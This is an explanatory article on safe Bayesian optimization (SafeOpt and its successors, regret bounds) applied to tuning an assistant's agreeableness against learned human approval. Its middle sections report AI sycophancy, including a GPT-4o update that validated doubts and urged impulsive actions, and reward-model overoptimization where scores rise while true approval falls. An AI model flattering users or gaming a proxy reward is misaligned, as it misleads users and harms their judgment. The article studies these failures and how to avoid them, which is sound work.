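# Safe exploration when optimizing against a learned model of human approval

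## What does it mean to explore safely while optimizing for human approval?

Safe exploration is the problem of finding a good option by trial while avoiding trials that do unacceptable harm. It arises when a learner can only find out how good an option is by trying it on something, or someone, that a bad trial can damage. Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods that guarantee, with high probability, that no trial falls below a threshold the user sets beforehand. Engineers use these methods to tune robots, and clinicians use them to tune electrical stimulators. Human approval is harder to optimize than a robot's speed because only people can supply the measurements, and they answer slowly and inconsistently. Developers therefore often train a model to predict people's answers and optimize the predicted approval instead.

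Suppose an AI assistant has one adjustable setting, x, between 0 and 1, that controls how agreeable it is. At 0 it contradicts users whenever it has grounds to, and at 1 it endorses whatever they say. (OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a similar control, a warmth menu with the choices More, Default and Less.) People rate the replies from 1 to 5, and the true approval of a setting, f(x), is the average rating that people would give to replies produced at x. The developer wants the setting with the highest f(x) but requires every reply to come from a setting where f(x) is at least the safety threshold, h = 3. At a setting with f(x) = 3.4, some users will still give a 2, which the theory treats as noise.

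The developer also needs a safe option to start from. Suppose earlier users have shown that x = 0.4 is safe, with an average of about 3.6. The example now has every part of the standard problem as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes it: an unknown function, noisy readings of it, a threshold, and a starting set of options known to be safe.

### Why try anything uncertain?

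A greedy search rule, which tries each option a little and then sticks with whatever looks best, can easily settle on a worse option. Suppose users respond to two settings with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and they like the better setting 80% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time. Each setting gets one trial. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the better setting gets a thumbs-down and the worse one a thumbs-up. The better setting's observed approval rate is then zero, while the worse one's stays above zero however many thumbs-downs it collects, so the greedy rule never tries the better setting again.

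In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) cite this trap as the classic example and report that it persists even with many more initial samples than one. They study users who each make several decisions in a row and so have some reason to experiment for their own benefit. Exploration still fails with positive probability in every instance of their model, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

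The greedy rule can get stuck on a worse setting even when a rating at one setting, such as 0.5, carries information about a similar one, such as 0.6. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses a "decoy", an option that looks best under a false account of the rewards and whose results fit the false and true accounts equally well. If early data happen to favour the false account, the greedy rule chooses the decoy permanently, because the results it observes there cannot correct the error.

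In some cases, the greedy rule does nearly as well as any algorithm could. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) proved this in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* for users who arrive in sufficiently varied situations. The variety supplies the information that deliberate exploration would otherwise have to gather. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in the features of each situation and that every feature varies randomly. An assistant with a single dial, set the same way for everyone, has no such variation, so it can learn about a setting of uncertain quality only by giving someone a reply at that setting.

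### Who bears the cost of a trial

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who gets an option that looks second-best so that later users can benefit from the knowledge. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that this conflicts with the duty in medicine to treat each patient as well as possible, because a trial can sacrifice one person's well-being for the benefit of others. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a search for spinal cord stimulator settings that would help tetraplegic patients grip, where bad settings can set back rehabilitation and are often painful.

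Evidence suggests that exploring in conversation can also do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which affirmed what they had done, and the rest talked to one that did not. After one conversation, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A trial at x = 0.9 can therefore affect how the person in the conversation treats others.

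### The surrogate and its confidence bounds

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation is noisy and takes a lot of time or other resources. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The learner fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to every result so far. It uses the surrogate to compute an acquisition function, which scores how useful a trial at each point would be. It then runs the trial with the highest score, adds the result to the data and starts again.

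The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After t trials it gives two numbers at every x: a mean μₜ(x), which is the current estimate of f(x), and a standard deviation σₜ(x), which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The kernel, k(x, x′), encodes how closely the values at two points go together. Typical kernels fall off with distance, so that a rating at 0.5 is informative about 0.55 and nearly useless at 0.95. The formulas are

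μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

where yₜ lists the ratings, Kₜ holds the kernel values between all pairs of settings tried, kₜ(x) holds those between x and each setting tried, λ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The ratings appear in the first formula and not in the second. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the learner has looked. It shrinks at the same pace whether the ratings fit the model or make nonsense of it.

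A confidence bound is the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. Suppose β = 2 and the surrogate gives setting 0.5 a mean of 3.9 with σ = 0.2, and setting 0.9 a mean of 3.8 with σ = 0.6. The bounds run from 3.5 to 4.3 at 0.5, and from 2.6 to 5.0 at 0.9. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the rule that always tries the point with the highest upper bound, here 0.9. A safe method cannot try 0.9, because the lower bound there is below the threshold h = 3. It tries only options in the safe set, those whose lower bound is at least h. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this type, enlarges that set step by step.

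For a safety guarantee the bound has to hold at all settings and all times at once:

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for every x and every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability that the user of the method will accept. Fiedler and colleagues give the multiplier that most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms use:

βₜ = ‖f‖ₖ + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

R is the size of the noise. The other two ingredients take more explaining, and both come up constantly in this field.

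The first, ‖f‖ₖ, is the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each kernel defines a class of functions, made up of sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums. The norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Suppose instead that two nearby points have a kernel value of 0.9, and that a function built from one positive and one negative bump goes from +1 at one point to −1 at the other. The bumps nearly cancel, so each needs a weight of magnitude 10, and the norm is about 4.5. Steep and wiggly functions therefore have large norms. A function outside the class has no finite norm, and the guarantee does not cover it. Because f is unknown, its norm is too, so in practice the user has to supply an upper limit.

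The second is the maximum information gain, γₜ, the most that t observations could reveal about the function:

γₜ = max ½ log det(I + λ⁻¹ K_A), over all sets A of t points

Here K_A contains the kernel values among the points in A. If the kernel makes all settings perfectly correlated, so that f is one unknown constant, then with λ = 1 a hundred ratings yield ½ log(101), or about 2.3. If the kernel treats a hundred settings as unrelated, one rating of each yields 50 log 2, or about 35. A small γ means that early trials reveal most of what can be learned about the function, so later trials add little.

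With modest values, such as a norm of 2 for the ratings measured from the middle of the scale, noise of one point, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.2 rather than 2. Even the setting 0.5 then fails the test, because 3.9 − 6.2 × 0.2 = 2.66, which is below 2.7. The developer must collect more ratings at settings already certified before trying a new one.

### Regret

Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best available option. The instantaneous regret of trial t is rₜ = max f − f(xₜ), and the cumulative regret is the sum Rₜ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ. An algorithm has "no regret" in the technical sense if the average, Rₜ/t, goes to zero. Simple regret is max f minus the highest f(x) among the settings tried so far. As Srinivas and colleagues note, simple regret can never exceed average regret, so a bound on cumulative regret also bounds simple regret. The learner cannot compute any of these quantities,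 because max f is unknown.

The appropriate measure of regret depends on who receives the replies during trials. If paid testers do all the rating and only the final setting ships, simple regret is appropriate. If every trial goes to a real user, each loss matters, so cumulative regret is the natural measure. Neither replaces the threshold, h = 3. If ninety-nine replies are worth 4.1 and one is worth 1.5, the average is excellent, but that one reply is still clearly below the threshold.

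### Comparisons, reward models and KL divergence

People often find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into information about f. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference in their values:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B)))

Two options with equal values each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their values differ by one unit, the higher-valued option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, 88%. Adding the same constant to every value changes none of these probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in value. This makes it difficult to enforce a fixed minimum value, such as 3.

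Comparisons are also the usual training data for a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's replies. In the usual method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to score the replies people preferred higher than the ones they rejected. The resulting function, f̂, is a proxy that the optimizer increases in place of f. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measurement and recommends checking it on comparisons held back from training.

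Developers then adjust the assistant to score well on f̂. Call its behaviour a policy, π, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible reply y. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the policy it started from, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always gives a reply that the old one gave 1 time in 32, the divergence is log 32, or about 3.5. The common training objective is the average predicted approval, f̂, minus τ times this divergence, so a larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the old one and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

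### Four arrangements for consulting people

The phrase "optimizing for approval" covers several procedures, which differ in what the learner observes and in who is exposed to a bad option.

(a) A person scores every option tried, so the learner observes f(x) plus noise, as the theory assumes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a clinical case close to this one. The algorithm proposed a setting for a spinal stimulator, the device ran it for 800 milliseconds, and the patient and therapists gave a safety score before the next proposal. The objective came from muscle recordings, so people judged only the safety constraint.

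(b) A person experiences two options and compares them. Each trial gives the learner one bit of information, which option won, but not how good either one was. The 2018 study of spinal stimulation used a preference-based method of this type to choose its electrode patterns.

(c) The learner queries a frozen reward model instead of people. It can observe f̂(x) any number of times, usually without noise, but it never observes f. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Who's in Charge?*, drawing 32 replies to each of 360 prompts and using a fixed model of human preferences to select among them. A query at x = 1 hurts no one here. Harm comes later, when the developer releases whatever scored best, and it can include overoptimization, where the score kept rising while true approval fell.

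(d) The developer retrains the reward model between rounds, so the learner's target changes. The learner observes f̂ within a round, and people judge a batch of options, ideally from the current policy, before the next round. Something similar happens in commercial practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training, and constant experiments with new reward signals.

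The safety proofs cover arrangement (a). Applying them to (c) takes some care, because a Gaussian process fitted to f̂ can predict f̂ exactly, with tiny, valid confidence bounds, and still give no information about how far f̂ is from f.

### Two gaps

That distance, between the model and people's recorded judgments, is the first of two gaps between what the optimizer increases and what anyone would want it to increase. It exists because data are finite and because the model may be unable to represent the pattern in them. In arrangement (a), the surrogate's standard deviation estimates this gap. In (c), further queries don't narrow it because they add no new judgments. Fresh judgments can at least reveal it. For example, f̂ is clearly wrong about a setting if it predicts a rating of 4.5 and fifty new users give an average of 2.8.

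The second gap is between those judgments and what people would endorse on reflection, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not reveal it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the others, though the sycophantic replies also left them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologize. The researchers did not later ask participants what they thought of the advice, so the results show that ratings can conflict with a plausible interest of the users, but not that they conflict with what users would conclude on reflection.

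Sharma and colleagues come closer to that verdict by examining thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in more than 500,000 conversations with the assistant Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were far below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgment, often with signs of regret. Where users had taken on a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they had not noticed. Users chose whether to give a rating, they rated whole conversations, and the data don't show how they would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if regret lowered ratings only when users became aware of the harm.

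An April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a public example. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the user data, then began withdrawing it within days because it was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward signal and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

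A deeper objection is that "what people would endorse on reflection" may not be fixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which stated preferences shift with the wording of a question and with whether people choose, rate or price the options. On that evidence, arrangements (a) and (b) could lead to different settings with no error in either. Kanwal and Tran also argue that interaction with AI systems changes what people want. If so, the trials themselves change f, which the standard theory assumes is fixed. This makes the second gap hard to measure, but the gap still exists, since people plainly do regret things they rated highly at the time.

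Suppose users rate setting 0.9 at 4.2 immediately, but would rate it 2.5 a week later. A safe optimizer whose surrogate perfectly predicts the immediate ratings will certify 0.9 as safe, and collecting more of those ratings will only narrow the confidence bounds around 4.2.

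## How can an optimizer avoid bad options it has never tried?

An optimizer can rule out a bad result at an untried setting if it knows how good a nearby setting is and how quickly approval can change between the two. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) built the SafeOpt algorithm on this inference. Suppose for now that immediate ratings are exactly what the developer cares about and that the learner observes them directly, as in arrangement (a).

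### Certifying a setting from its neighbours

SafeOpt needs a limit on how steeply approval can change, known as a Lipschitz constant, L. The approval of two settings may differ by at most L times the distance between them. With L = 6, moving the assistant's dial by 0.1 changes the average rating by at most 0.6. A certified setting x then certifies another setting x′ whenever

ℓₜ(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ h

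where ℓₜ(x) is the lower confidence bound at x.

Suppose the developer starts from x = 0.30, where past ratings give an estimate of 4.2 with a half-width of 0.3. The lower bound is therefore 3.9, or 0.9 above the threshold of 3. With a maximum slope of 6, approval can't fall by more than 0.9 within a distance of 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, so every setting from 0.15 to 0.45 is safe, although nobody has rated a reply at 0.45. The developer now collects ratings at 0.45, which raise the lower bound there to 3.6. The new margin of 0.6 extends the safe range by another 0.1, to 0.55. If the ratings had raised the bound only to 3.06, the range would have grown by 0.01. The steps get shorter as approval nears the threshold, and the search stalls before crossing it.

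For each setting, SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has computed so far. The lower bound can rise but never fall, so a certified setting stays certified however low its later ratings are. This is harmless as long as the bounds are valid. The starting settings are certified before any trial, because SafeOpt initializes their lower bounds at the safety threshold h.

Whoever supplies the starting set therefore has to be right that it is safe. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), roboticists can often get safe but poorly performing parameters from a simulation or domain knowledge. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) takes its starting set from experience with other antenna-tuning problems. For an assistant, the obvious candidate is the version people already use.

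### Which certified setting to try next

SafeOpt spends its trials on two kinds of certified setting:

- Potential maximizers could still turn out to be the best certified setting. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
- Potential expanders could enlarge the safe set. If their true value were as high as their upper bound, they would certify at least one new setting.

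A setting can be both. Among all the settings that qualify, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest confidence interval. Suppose the safe set runs from 0.15 to 0.55 and the surrogate gives these bounds:

| Setting | Confidence bounds | Width | Could be the best? | Range it would certify at its upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 0.4 | No | 0.27 to 0.53 |
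| 0.45 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| 0.55 | 2.9 to 3.8 | 0.9 | No | 0.42 to 0.68 |

SafeOpt skips 0.40, because that setting cannot be the best and testing it cannot certify any new settings as safe. It tries 0.55 instead. That setting cannot be the best either, since its upper bound of 3.8 is below the lower bound of 3.9 at 0.30, but a good result there would certify settings up to 0.68. The surrogate's own lower bound at 0.55 is 2.9, below the threshold, so the setting is certified only because of the slope limit and the ratings at 0.45.

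GP-UCB, the rule that Srinivas and colleagues analysed, picks the setting with the highest upper bound, whether or not that setting is certified safe. Sui and colleagues also tested a compromise called Safe-UCB, which picks the highest upper bound within the safe set. Here it would pick 0.30, whose upper bound is 4.5. It would not try 0.55 while safe settings with higher upper bounds remain, so its safe set can stop growing too early.

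SafeOpt can stop once no interval among the potential maximizers and expanders is wider than η, the desired accuracy. It then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

### The theorem

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many options, and f changes no faster than L allows.
- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most a known number B.
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size has a known limit.
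- The starting set contains at least one option, and all its options really are safe.
- The multiplier follows βₜ² = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_η − η for every t ≥ t*

Here xₜ is the option tried in round t, x̂ₜ is the option SafeOpt would recommend at that point, and f*_η is the best value in the reachable set, the part of the domain that a safe search can get to. The waiting time t* is the smallest whole number for which

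t* / (β²_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C (N + 1) / η²

where N is the number of reachable options and C = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²), with σ here standing for the size of the noise.

The safety half of the proof relies on the confidence bounds containing f everywhere and at all times, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, a certified option's value is at least h, because its neighbour's value is at least the lower bound and the slope limit restricts how far the value can drop between them. SafeOpt tries only certified options, so every trial then meets the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the chance that a run includes any unsafe trial is at most 5%, however many trials it has.

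Proving near-optimality takes more steps. While the safe set stays the same, each trial narrows the widest interval among the maximizers and expanders, and γ limits how many trials this can take. Once every expander's interval is narrower than η, either the safe set grows or it already contains everything reachable. The safe set can grow at most N times. When it stops growing, the intervals at the potential maximizers are narrow enough that the option chosen as best is at most η worse than the best reachable option.

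The constants are very loose. With the earlier values (a norm of 2, so B = 4, with γ = 5 and δ = 0.05), this formula gives a β of about 470 at the tenth trial, so the bounds would extend 470 standard deviations each way. Later analyses use the formula that gave 6.2 for the same values. Even with β = 6.2 and γ held at 5, the waiting time is roughly 370,000 trials for noise of one point, 40 reachable settings and η = 0.5. Sui and colleagues ran their experiments for 100 to 300 trials. The waiting time is a worst case and is useful mainly as proof that the search finishes.

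The safety guarantee needs only valid lower bounds and a safe starting point, so researchers can compute the bounds in other ways. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still samples only where the lower bound clears the threshold, but computes the bounds differently. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also uses its own confidence intervals, and proves safety and near-optimality with them.

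### Why no safe method can promise the best option

The theorem compares SafeOpt with the best reachable option, which may be worse than the best option overall. To define what is reachable, Sui and colleagues ask which options could be certified by someone who knew f to within η everywhere in the current safe set S:

R_η(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − η − L |x − x′| ≥ h

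Applying this step to the starting set again and again, until nothing new appears, gives the reachable set.

Suppose approval falls to 2.8 at 0.7, where the assistant agrees with users in a way they find grating, then rises to a peak near 1 that is higher than approval anywhere below 0.7. SafeOpt stops before reaching 0.7, so it never finds the peak.

No method with the same information could safely try settings outside the reachable set. For any such setting z, there is a second function that matches f inside the set and decreases outside it as steeply as the slope limit allows. This function would have produced the same ratings at every setting the method could safely try, but it is below the threshold at z. A method that tries z when approval follows f would also try z when approval follows the second function, and would then give someone an unacceptable reply.

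This argument uses only the slope limit. A kernel and a bound on the norm might also rule out the steep second function, so a method that certifies options using the surrogate can sometimes certify more of them. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies any option whose own lower bound is at least h. It expands more aggressively, and the total number of options replaces N + 1 in the waiting time. They note that in practice one can drop the slope limit and certify from the confidence bounds alone.

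### Synthetic functions and film ratings

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that met its assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid. For each function, they ran each algorithm for 100 trials from each of 100 random safe starting points. They took the slope limit from the gradients of other functions drawn from the same process. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so a number of times. SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to expand past low-value points on the boundary and got stuck at a local optimum. Regret was measured against the best value that could be reached safely, and GP-UCB's was negative because its unsafe trials led it to higher values.

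Their second test is closer to optimizing for approval, because human ratings served as both the objective and the constraint. The MovieLens data contain ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used some users' ratings to learn 20 numerical features for each film and the typical spread of tastes. This gave a Gaussian process over each new user's ratings before that user had rated anything. The algorithms then recommended films for 300 rounds and received the user's actual rating each time. The safety threshold was the mean of all ratings.

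For one user, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which made unsafe recommendations very rarely. When the researchers let the search continue after a violation, GP-UCB covered nearly the whole reachable set, but the films it chose had lower ratings on average and varied more. All three algorithms found a top-rated film quickly, so GP-UCB gained little from its unrestricted exploration.

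This is encouraging for arrangement (a), where a person answers every query. But the algorithms could only pick films that the user had already rated. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so the films a user would have hated most were probably missing from the test. The confidence bounds also depended on new users having tastes like those of users in the training data.

A third test used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, with a kernel fitted to 351 recorded stimulations. The results were similar. GP-UCB soon violated the safety threshold, and the other two methods explored most of the reachable set safely.

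### Giving safety its own function

In SafeOpt, an option is unsafe only if its score on the objective is too low. This criterion proved inadequate when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a controller to move a small quadrotor drone one metre quickly and accurately. They scored each setting by its tracking error and used a minimum score as the only safety constraint. The search certified very aggressive settings, which tracked well in theory but amplified measurement noise. The researchers aborted the experiment after the first serious crash.

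Their extension, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), models each safety requirement as a separate unknown function, gᵢ, with its own confidence bounds. An option enters the safe set only if it passes the certification test for every constraint. The algorithm then tries the maximizer or expander with the widest interval on any of the functions. The theorem carries over, with its safety guarantee covering all constraints at once, if the objective and the constraints all satisfy the norm assumption. On the drone, the researchers added a constraint that it rotate no faster than 0.5 radians per second. The search stayed within this limit and improved performance by increasing the damping. However, they had fixed β at 2, so the run shows that the method can work in practice, but the theorem's safety guarantee did not apply to it.

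A developer of the assistant could likewise maximize users' ratings while requiring a separate score, such as expert testers' assessment of the advice, to stay above its own threshold. Someone would still have to measure that score at every trial. SafeOpt-MC allows for noisy measurements of a constraint but assumes they are centred on the true value. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) addresses the harder case in which parts of the constraint are themselves estimates, so nobody observes its true value.

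Safety can also depend on circumstances. The same agreeable reply may be fine for someone choosing a paint colour and harmful to someone planning to stop a medication. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat such circumstances as a context, which the optimizer observes but does not choose, and compute a separate safe set for each context. The surrogate can use data from one context to help certify options in a similar one. They used this method to safely raise the drone's speed around a circle from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. The guarantee holds only if every context that comes up has at least one option already known to be safe; otherwise, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

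### Expanding the safe set before optimizing

SafeOpt-MC compares the widths of intervals that may be in different units. If approval runs from 1 to 5 and the expert score from 0 to 1, the widest interval will usually be on approval, and the search will neglect the constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* presents an algorithm, StageOpt, that avoids the comparison. StageOpt first tries only potential expanders until their intervals on the safety functions are narrow enough, then runs GP-UCB inside the resulting safe set.

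Splitting the search into two stages is convenient when people supply the measurements, because a clinician can first ask a patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable and ask later whether it works. In simulations with 30 combinations of functions and 10 starting points each, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. If the best option is close to the start, however, mapping the whole safe set first wastes trials.

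In the spinal stimulation study, one patient went through 564 trials over ten weeks. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region, and after about 400 it found patterns better than their best choice. It never tried an unsafe pattern. However, the theory assumes that the patient's response doesn't change during the search, and with only one patient, some of the late improvement could be due to recovery.

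### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

Engineers rarely know the slope limit. If they set it too low, SafeOpt certifies options it shouldn't, and if they set it too high, the safe set hardly grows. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a slope limit. It certifies an option when the surrogate's own lower bound is high enough, and it chooses trials by estimating how much a rating at a safe setting x would reduce uncertainty about whether another setting z is safe.

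The algorithm measures uncertainty about z by the entropy of whether the value at z is at or above the threshold. Suppose the surrogate gives z = 0.6 a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that it is safe is about 58%, and the entropy is 0.68, close to the maximum of log 2, or 0.69. A setting with a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 is almost certainly safe, so its entropy is nearly zero. The value of a trial at x is the largest expected drop in entropy it would produce at any z. A trial at 0.55 would give the developer a lot of information about 0.6, but a trial at 0.2 would give almost none. The algorithm compares this gain with the information a trial would give about the best value in the safe set, and runs the trial with the larger of the two.

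Without a slope limit, the reachable set has to be defined differently. Bottero and colleagues consider every Gaussian process with the chosen kernel whose confidence bounds contain the true constraint and whose uncertainty is at most η throughout the current safe set. An option is reachable in one step if it would be certified as safe under every such process. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm certifies every reachable option and learns the value of the best reachable option to any desired precision.

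On 50 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the algorithm performed about as well as SafeOpt. Both had a violation rate of 0.001, compared with 0.379 for an unconstrained search. The algorithm did better than SafeOpt on a function that stays just above the threshold for a long stretch before rising to its best value. SafeOpt got through that stretch quickly only when its slope limit was well chosen. The information-based rule also accounts for noise that differs between options, which matters for human ratings if people agree more about some replies than others. The guarantee still requires a suitable kernel and a bound on the norm.

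### Crossing to a separate safe region

None of the methods so far can reach the peak beyond 0.7. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for robots that can sometimes reach such a region, because it drops the impossibility argument's assumption that a trial cannot be interrupted. A robot usually takes some time to fall over, so a controller that monitors it can interrupt the trial.

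GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt steps. It then learns the states (the robot's positions and speeds) from which a known safe controller can still recover. After that, it tests controllers from anywhere in the search space, switching to the safe one whenever the robot gets close to the edge of these states. If a test finishes without a switch, the new controller joins the safe set, and SafeOpt explores around it. With high probability, GoSafe finds the global optimum to within η if the best controller always keeps the robot within the states from which GoSafe has learned it can recover.

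Baumann and colleagues compared SafeOpt and GoSafe on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. SafeOpt stayed in the safe region where it started. GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. However, GoSafe needed far more trials than SafeOpt, including 100 just to learn where recovery was possible.

For the assistant, the nearest equivalent would be a human reviewer who reads each experimental reply and replaces bad ones before the user sees them. The developer could then test settings beyond 0.7, but only if the reviewer could reliably recognize replies that would leave the user worse off.

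### When violations during the search are acceptable

Constrained Bayesian optimization is easy to confuse with safe Bayesian optimization because both look for the best option that meets a constraint. Stenger and colleagues treat them as separate problems. Safe optimization requires every trial to satisfy the constraint, while constrained optimization requires this only of the final answer and allows any number of bad trials along the way.

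Baumann and colleagues ran a popular constrained method on the same pendulum. In two runs, it found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after only 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. A sturdy pendulum can withstand that many failures, but they would have badly damaged a more fragile machine.

Making a constrained method more cautious isn't a good way to make it safe. The StageOpt paper describes a test that limited the failure probability to 0.001 in each of 100 trials, to match an overall limit of 0.1. The method became so cautious that it failed to find the best option.

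The developer's problem depends on who sees the trials. If each trial sends a reply to a real user, as in arrangement (a), the developer needs a safe method. In arrangement (c), which uses a frozen reward model, a constrained method can search faster and cross the dip at 0.7, but the reward model's score is then the only evidence that the released option is safe.

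## What do the regret bounds promise, and what does a wrong model cost?

SafeOpt's theorem limits how long the algorithm takes to find a good setting. Its only limit on users' losses during the search is that every trial must stay above the threshold. A regret bound limits the total loss, and the best-known one, for GP-UCB, can be derived in a few lines from valid confidence bounds.

### From confidence bounds to regret

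GP-UCB tries the setting xₜ with the highest upper confidence bound. Let x* be the setting with the highest true approval. If the bounds are valid, f(x*) is at most the upper bound at x*. That is no higher than the upper bound at xₜ, or GP-UCB would have chosen x* instead. Meanwhile, f(xₜ) is at least the lower bound at xₜ. Therefore

rₜ = f(x*) − f(xₜ) ≤ 2βₜ σₜ₋₁(xₜ)

A trial can lose at most the width of the confidence interval at the setting tried. In the first example, the interval at setting 0.9 is 2.4 points wide, with β = 2 and σ = 0.6. Large losses are possible only where the learner is very uncertain, which is also where it learns the most from a trial.

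To bound the total, add up these widths. Since βₜ never decreases, R_T is at most 2β_T times the sum of the standard deviations, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ σₜ₋₁(xₜ) ≤ √( T · Σ σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ) )

Srinivas and colleagues connect the squares to information. They show that T trials reveal exactly ½ Σ log(1 + σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ)/λ) about the function, which by definition cannot exceed γ_T. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, it follows that the squares add up to at most 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/λ), and so

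R_T ≤ β_T √( C T γ_T ), with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/λ)

With the values used earlier (β of about 6.2, γ = 5 and noise of one point), the bound is about 47√T. After 100 trials, this allows an average loss of 4.7 points per trial. The loss on a scale from 1 to 5 can't exceed 4 points, so the bound guarantees nothing at that stage. If γ stayed at 5, the bound on average loss after 10,000 trials would be 0.47 points.

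### What "no regret" allows

If γ grows slowly enough, the bound grows more slowly than T, and the average regret tends to zero in the long run. An algorithm with this property has no regret in the technical sense, but it can keep giving people bad replies. Suppose an algorithm gives the best reply every time except on trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it gives one that is worse by 3 points. After 10,000 trials it has given 100 bad replies, and its average regret is 0.03. After a million it has given 1,000 bad replies, and its average regret is 0.003.

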